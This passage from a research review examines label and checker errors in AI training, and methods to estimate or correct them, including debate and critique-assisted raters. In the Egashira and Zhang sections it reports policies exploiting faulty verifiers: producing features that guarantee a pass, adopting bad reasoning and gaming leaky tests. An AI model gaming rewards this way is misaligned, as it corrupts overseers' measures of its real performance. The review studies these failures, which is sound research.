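They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, then used a maths program and a GPT-5 judge to find and remove "wrong" answers that matched, which cut the dataset by 16.4%. A manual check of 100 remaining answers found none that were right. The model trained on the 12,769 remaining problems scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, than a model trained on correct answers. It scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two school maths competitions. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer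 in the required format.

These losses are substantial, but "destructive" overstates the effect of small error rates. The average loss across the benchmarks was 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

J does not predict these results well. When the key is always wrong, right answers never pass and some wrong ones do, so J is negative and the policy should have collapsed. It didn't, perhaps because only one particular wrong answer passed on each problem, and learning it had little effect on the policy's answers to other problems. In another test, Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the key, and accuracy fell well below the original model's. It should have stayed about the same, because hardly any answer would match such a key and J would be close to zero.

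Zhu and Kang then studied human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query meant to retrieve the answer. They reviewed 600 training examples, with one researcher proposing corrections and another checking them, and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower on a separately corrected test set.

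Averaging J over all the examples would largely obscure this loss. If correct queries always fail when the key is wrong, the verifier's sensitivity across the original 600 examples is about 38%. Wrong queries rarely pass, so J is positive and Rad and colleagues' model would predict slower learning. But the average combines 228 examples that give good feedback with 372 that give none or reward a mistake, and the same examples are wrong on every pass through the data.

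Zhu and Kang also tried adjusting the rewards for the share of wrong labels. This did not restore the lost accuracy on the maths problems, even when they used the true share, and it gave no consistent improvement on the database questions.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can check perfectly, and built faults into the checker. Some faults were random, and others depended on a feature of the answer that the models could learn to produce or avoid. The models started at about 20% accuracy or a little below, and the table shows their accuracy on new problems after training.

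| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with a harmless feature | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with a feature linked to bad reasoning | 0.6% | 2.0% |

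Random checker errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo3-7B finished well behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. When the checker was biased against a common format, the policy could use another one. Even when the checker at first rejected nearly every correct answer because of the policy's writing style, the policy changed its style and then kept improving. The policy can adapt this way only if it can write a correct answer that the checker accepts, so it gets no useful feedback on a topic where the checker rejects every answer.

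Faults that let wrong answers pass were worse because the policy could learn to exploit them. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, it was soon passing almost every wrong answer. All the answers in a group then got the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. Training also stalled when a harmless feature guaranteed a pass. When the feature came with bad reasoning, the policy adopted the bad reasoning and accuracy collapsed.

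Egashira and colleagues explored this difference in 51 further runs, each with a different phrase that guaranteed a pass. Before training, they measured whether answers containing the phrase were better or worse than average. Common phrases that went with wrong answers tended to cause a collapse, while phrases that went with right answers tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually did little harm, because training reduced their use before the policy could benefit from them.

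The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the policies' final accuracy. In one comparison, the researchers restricted the checker that accepted close answers so that it accepted them only if they were on one side of the right answer. The restricted checker initially passed fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up less accurate, apparently because it rewarded them for guessing too high or too low.

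These results are consistent with the formula for the advantage gap, which describes the average effect at a given moment. But J can change as the policy learns, just as human raters' error rates can. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and the 5% of wrong answers that have a certain feature, so J is 0.95. If the policy learns to put that feature in every answer, all its wrong answers pass and J falls to zero.

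When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth step, policies that would otherwise have plateaued mostly kept improving. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step. The policies usually still produced the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Test suites that pass wrong programs

Egashira and colleagues designed their faults to be easy to study, and errors in existing test suites may be harder for a policy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with MBPP, the collection of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+ later added about 105 more. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 problems in two sets of five runs, which differed only in whether the reward came from the original tests or the extra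 ones.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems, the models trained with those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the models trained with the extra tests. The upper end of the estimate was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set before running the experiment, which is good evidence that the loss was small. Results were similar for two other model families.

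The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which the main model earned a reward for a program that failed the extra tests. His weighted estimate was that only about 48% of these programs were wrong. Many of the apparent errors in the original tests therefore came from faults in the extra tests or disputes about what the problem required.

The original tests make the same mistakes every time, as a wrong answer key does, but they give a more useful reward than a wrong key. A correct program usually still passes, so J for that problem is positive or, at worst, close to zero. With a wrong key, correct answers fail, so J is zero or negative.

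The policies also didn't learn to exploit the errors more as training went on. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the extra tests was already at its long-run level in the first few steps. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and the 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models were already making, without teaching them a general method for getting wrong programs past the checker.

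The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps. The errors did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. A stronger model trained for much longer might still find a pattern that these models missed.

### Do the conflicting results fit together?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They say that Plesner and colleagues' results do not conflict with Zhu and Kang's, because Plesner's team reversed rewards at random while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes. Their argument is convincing, though limited, and Egashira and colleagues' controlled experiments are the best evidence for it.

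Wrong answer keys don't fit the rule as well. Gupta and Joshi class them among the errors that a policy can't exploit, but Zhu and Kang's model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong key as from the correct one, which it could do by repeating its usual mistakes. No single behavior would have earned a reward on every problem, which may be why the model lost some accuracy instead of collapsing. It therefore matters how widely a policy can exploit an error, as well as whether it can exploit it at all.

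The effect of checker error also depends on the policy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and 76% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

Even random rewards, which had nothing to do with the answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. A side effect of the training algorithm may have strengthened a useful habit the Qwen model already had. The test problems may also have been in its earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about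 the explanation, but a rise in this model's score is poor evidence that a reward was accurate.

This weakness affects much of the research. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Zhu and Kang's main experiment also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although they included competition problems published after that model's release. Their database experiments and Egashira and colleagues' work with OLMo make it less likely that persistent errors harm only Qwen models.

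RLVR has no single limit on how much checker error it can tolerate, and the same checker can have different error rates on different models' answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that worked without an answer key and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward.

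## How can labels be improved without a perfect authority?

Measuring how often a checker errs requires better labels than the checker's own. No source of labels is perfect, but a developer can often improve on the existing ones by trusting something narrower: a small set of careful labels, an outcome that matters more than an expert's opinion, a rater's ability to check one small point, or the consistency of a model's answers. Each method can correct systematic errors in the original labels, unless those errors also affect what the developer is trusting.

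### A small sample of better labels

Suppose an LLM judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. Experts then grade 200 more answers, picked at random from the same source, and pass 116 of them (58%). The judge passes 142 of the 200, because it passes 30 that the experts fail and fails 4 that they pass. So it overstates the pass rate by 26/200, or 13 percentage points, and subtracting 13 from 70 gives a corrected pass rate of 57%.

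This method is called **prediction-powered inference**. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

estimate = average prediction on the large set − average of (prediction − trusted label) on the small set

With *n* trusted labels and *N* other predictions, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − trusted label)/*n* + variance of predictions/*N*)

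In the example, the margin of error is 5.5 points, compared with 6.8 points using only the experts' 200 grades. The experts would have to grade about 310 answers to get the same precision without the judge.

The judge's errors can follow any pattern, because the experts' sample measures their average effect directly. The method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction does. But the experts' sample has to represent the answers that the judge graded alone. The method also corrects only the average, so the developer still doesn't know which of the 10,000 answers the judge got wrong.

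The method can greatly reduce the number of trusted labels needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 trusted labels with the help of an image model, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 21 instead of 35 to show that the Amazon had lost forest. However, the "gold-standard" galaxy labels came from volunteers in a citizen science project, so the method reduced how many of those labels were needed without making them more accurate.

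Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than using the trusted labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens for PPI++, the version that gives a poor predictor less weight. With *n* trusted labels and normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and trusted labels is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102.

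### Deciding which cases an expert should label

A developer who needs a correct label for each case, not just a correct average, can have a model label the easy cases and experts label the rest. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, show how to do this with a guarantee, such as a 95% chance that at most 5% of the labels are wrong:

1. A model labels every case and gives an uncertainty score for each label.
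2. Experts label a random sample of cases, including some on which the model was confident.
3. The developer uses the sample to find how far up the uncertainty scale the model's labels can stand before their errors might exceed 5% of the dataset.
4. Experts label every case above that point.

With the language model GPT-4o, this reduced the number of expert labels needed by 14% for the political bias of news articles, 18% for misinformation and 28% for headlines' stance on global warming. Using GPT-4o's labels alone would have produced error rates of 38%, 19% and 25%, respectively. For the news articles, choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet case by case increased the reduction from 14% to 42%. On ImageNet, an image model reduced the number of expert labels needed by about 60%.

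Keeping a model's confident labels without checking them, as many developers do, gives no such guarantee. In the global warming data, 10% of the labels were wrong when Candès and colleagues kept every label with a stated uncertainty below 10%. Under their own method, the experts' random sample would reveal a model's confident mistakes, and the experts would then label more cases.

"Wrong" here means different from the expert's label. If the "expert" is a standard biopsy and a model labels all the men with an 80% chance of a hard-to-reach prostate tumour "no cancer", the measured error rate for those men will be 17%, although the true rate is 80%.

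### Correcting the labels that train a model

Trusted labels can also improve training. The correction by Natarajan and colleagues uses the same error rates for every case, but raters make more mistakes on some answers than on others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of clean ratings to estimate error rates for each answer separately.

Suppose raters dislike 10% of the good answers of a certain kind and like 30% of the bad ones, so J is 0.6. CleanRM converts a recorded "like" (1) to (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or 1.17, and a "dislike" (0) to (0 − 0.3)/0.6, or −0.5. Neither value is a possible rating, but the average of the converted ratings matches the share of good answers. If half of these answers are good, raters like 60% of them, and the average is 0.6 × 1.17 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

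CleanRM trains a second network to estimate the error rates from the content of each answer. It adjusts the estimates until the converted ratings, paired with their answers, resemble the clean ratings paired with theirs. It measures resemblance using optimal transport, which finds the smallest total change that would turn one collection of pairs into the other. CleanRM then trains the reward model with a loss corrected for the estimated rates.

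Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets by keeping 5% of the training ratings clean and reversing some of the others. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test ratings that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted the ratings less accurately than always predicting their average would.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all answers | CleanRM |
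|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate error rates clearly helped. Policies trained with the corrected reward models also got higher safety scores than those trained with uncorrected ones. But the researchers used another reward model's predictions to choose which ratings to reverse, and the resulting errors may be easier for a network to learn than those of a tired or hurried rater. They also treated the scores already in the dataset as "clean", so a fault like the UltraFeedback scoring bug would have counted as correct.

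Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply prediction-powered inference to the training loss. They start with the average loss on a large set of answer pairs labelled by an AI judge. On a smaller set with both AI and trusted labels, they measure how much using the AI labels changes the loss, then subtract that change from the average. They reweight the smaller set to match the larger one if the two contain different kinds of answers.

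In one test, researchers trained a policy to summarise posts, using trusted labels for 20% of the pairs and labels from a judge they had altered to favour long summaries. The judge agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. The policy's summaries beat reference summaries 71.8% of the time when it trained on a plain mixture of both kinds of label, 74.6% with the correction and 81.6% when every label was trusted. The correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the plain mixture and fully trusted labels.

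The trusted labels for that test came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for people and also judged the final summaries. A GPT-6 model that had played no part in training also preferred the corrected policy, by a similar margin. In a test on dialogue, however, the improvement measured by the GPT-6 model was smaller than the margin of error. These results show that Xia and colleagues can move a policy towards a chosen source of labels, but they don't show that the labels from that source are correct.

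### When the trusted labels share the bias

Suppose the experts who graded the 200 answers mistakenly accepted 10 persuasive wrong ones, and only 106 were actually correct. The corrected pass rate would be about 5 points too high.

Chew and Williams (2026) simulated this problem in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. A classifier scored 50,000 items, two human coders labelled a tenth of them, and an expert adjudicated some of the coders' cases. The simulation tested how well different methods estimated the strength with which one feature predicted the correct label, a slope whose true value was 1. Methods that treated the output of the classifier, one coder or the coders' majority vote as correct underestimated the slope by between 0.41 and 0.85. In 1,000 runs of each of three scenarios, these methods' 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Voting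 didn't help because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

Their solution is to use the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. The usual arbiter sees only disagreements, but here the expert must also review some cases on which the coders agree. Suppose two coders agree on 800 cases and disagree on 200. The expert reviews half of the disagreements and a random 5% of the agreements, which is 40 cases. If the expert overturns 4 of those 40, each represents 20 cases, so the coders probably made the same mistake on about 80 of the 800.

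The method removed almost all the bias in the simulations. Compared with using the expert's labels alone, it also reduced the typical error by 10% to 17%, except in the hardest scenario, where the coders' labels added almost nothing. But Chew and Williams found that the method keeps any bias in the expert's labels. An expert who reads the same flat photograph as the coders will miss the same swelling, so the trusted sample's labels should be based on a different kind of evidence wherever possible.

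### Training on outcomes instead of opinions

A developer can also use what happened to the patient as the label, instead of an expert's verdict. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. An American research team instead trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray images to predict how much pain the patient reported, and tested it on 11,320 images from other patients.

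Black patients' reported pain averaged 10.6 points higher than other patients' on the study's scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, so the grades explained only 9% of it. It fell to 6.1 points among patients with the same predicted pain, so the network's predictions explained 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out, and training a model to copy the grades would not have rewarded learning it.

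The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of label. With Black patients in its training set, the network explained about 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, but only 2.3 times as much when an equally large set left them out. The team also checked whether the network was simply recognising a patient's race, and found that it still predicted pain within racial groups.

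Reported pain has errors too. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and much of the rest may have nothing to do with the knee. Painkillers can also make a damaged knee hurt less. Black patients in this study had about twice the odds of taking opioids, so their reported pain may have understated the damage. Replacing the grade with predicted pain would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but the team could not test whether the extra operations would have helped.

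Choosing the wrong outcome to predict can make matters worse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used program meant to find patients who needed extra care, but which predicted their healthcare costs instead of their illness. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

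Suppose two people are equally ill, but one gets $10,000 of treatment and the other, who has trouble reaching a doctor, gets $6,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second person as healthier. Both labels record spending correctly, so checking the bills for mistakes would not reveal the problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* traces the bias to unequal access to care, which led the health system to spend less on Black patients.

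An outcome can therefore avoid an expert's mistakes only if it relates to the target fact in the same way for different kinds of people. Testing this usually requires a second measurement, such as signs of uncontrolled illness to compare with spending. Many outcomes also can't be observed in some cases, as described earlier, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date and treatment hides how a tumour would have developed.

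### Helping a rater to see the mistake

When the outcome is unavailable or would come too late, a developer can try to improve the rater's judgement, for example by having a model write a critique that points to a possible fault for the rater to check. A rater can take hours to find a bug in a long program, but may need only a minute to confirm one on a line the critique names.

Suppose a rater checks 50 correct programs and 50 faulty ones. Alone, the rater approves all the correct programs but notices only 15 of the faults. A critic points out 21 of the 35 missed faults, and the rater confirms them. The critic also reports nonexistent faults in 10 of the correct programs, and the rater believes 5 of these reports. The rater now approves 90% of correct programs and 28% of faulty ones, so J rises from 0.30 to 0.62. A policy trained on these verdicts can still learn to produce the kinds of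 fault the critic misses. A critic built from the same model as the policy may miss the faults the policy tends to make.

In **debate**, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a rater picks the winner. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes, and the argument should narrow to a point the rater can settle. If the models disagree about whether a character in a long novel left before a fire, one can quote the sentence that describes the departure, and the rater needs to check only that passage. Debate depends on a lie being harder to defend than to expose, which won't be the case if both models make the same mistake, if the decisive evidence is too technical for the rater, or if the model with the wrong answer argues better.

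A developer can also split a task into parts small enough to check. Each judgement is then easier, but the rater has to make more of them. If a proof has 20 steps and a rater judges each one correctly 98% of the time, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Checking parts separately can also miss mistakes in how they fit together. Two pieces of a program may each work correctly alone but fail together because one measures distance in feet and the other in metres.

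All three methods rely on the rater to check the evidence rather than defer to the model. This is a weakness because people often follow a model's advice, as the specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' study did, and LLM judges can give in to pressure, as they did in Wu's experiment. Giving the rater something to verify, such as a line number or a quotation, should be safer than recommending a verdict.

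Testing whether such help works also requires better labels than the assisted rater's. Researchers can get them by hiding the source text from the rater or by using problems experts have already solved. Success in these tests is weaker evidence that the help works on problems no expert can solve, where the critic or the debaters might share a mistake that nobody knows how to find.

### Labels from a model's own consistency

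Some methods use no outside labels. In 2025, Wen, who had led the experiment on misled raters, proposed **unsupervised elicitation** with other colleagues. This method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For example, if three solutions to a problem give 20, 21 and 22, at most one can be labelled correct. The developer then trains the model on these labels. As in weak-to-strong generalisation, the aim is to bring out knowledge that the model already has.

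No person supplies the labels, so human raters' mistakes can't enter through them, but the labels can be consistent and still false. For example, if a list of medical claims includes popular myths, a model could predict the labels from one another whether "true" meant "supported by evidence" or "widely believed". Simple rules of logic may not separate these two meanings, because a popular myth can be consistent with the claims that follow from it. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout can also leave the labels just as predictable, like the reversed solution to Hui and Walter's equations.

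The method therefore assumes that the most coherent pattern in the model's answers is the one the developer wants. The developer can test this with a few outside labels. If "supported by evidence" and "widely believed" give different labels for 30% of the claims, a random sample of 10 has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one on which they differ. A doctor could label those 10 claims, but the doctor's labels would have to follow the evidence, and the check would reveal little about a subject on which the doctor believed the same myths.

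### What to record with each label

None of these corrections is possible later if a dataset contains only the final labels. Five kinds of record would let a later user estimate many of the errors:

| Record | What a later user can do with it |
|---|---|
| Who or what produced the label, including the model version | Compare labellers, and avoid counting two labels from the same source as independent |
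| The evidence that the labeller saw | Identify errors that the evidence could not reveal, such as a tumour that the needle missed |
| The version of the labelling rules | Distinguish a change in the cases from a change in the definition |
| Each person's vote before any discussion, with their confidence | Measure disagreement and estimate each labeller's error rates |
| How each case was selected for labelling or review, and with what probability | Check for verification bias, and scale results from a sample up to the whole dataset |

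*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows the value of recording where each label came from. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in its test set, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. A judge's agreement with this test set is therefore mostly agreement with another model. If the source of each label is recorded, a user can calculate the judge's agreement with the human experts separately, although with only 15 directories, one changed verdict would move the result by almost 7 percentage points.

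Selection probabilities are easy to leave out of a dataset, and they are hard to reconstruct later. Chew and Williams recommend storing them with the labels because their correction depends on these probabilities. In the example with two coders, the expert overturned 4 of the labels on which the coders had agreed. A user who knows that the expert reviewed a random 5% of those labels can estimate that about 80 are wrong. Without that record, the dataset would appear to have had only 4 such errors, all of them already corrected.
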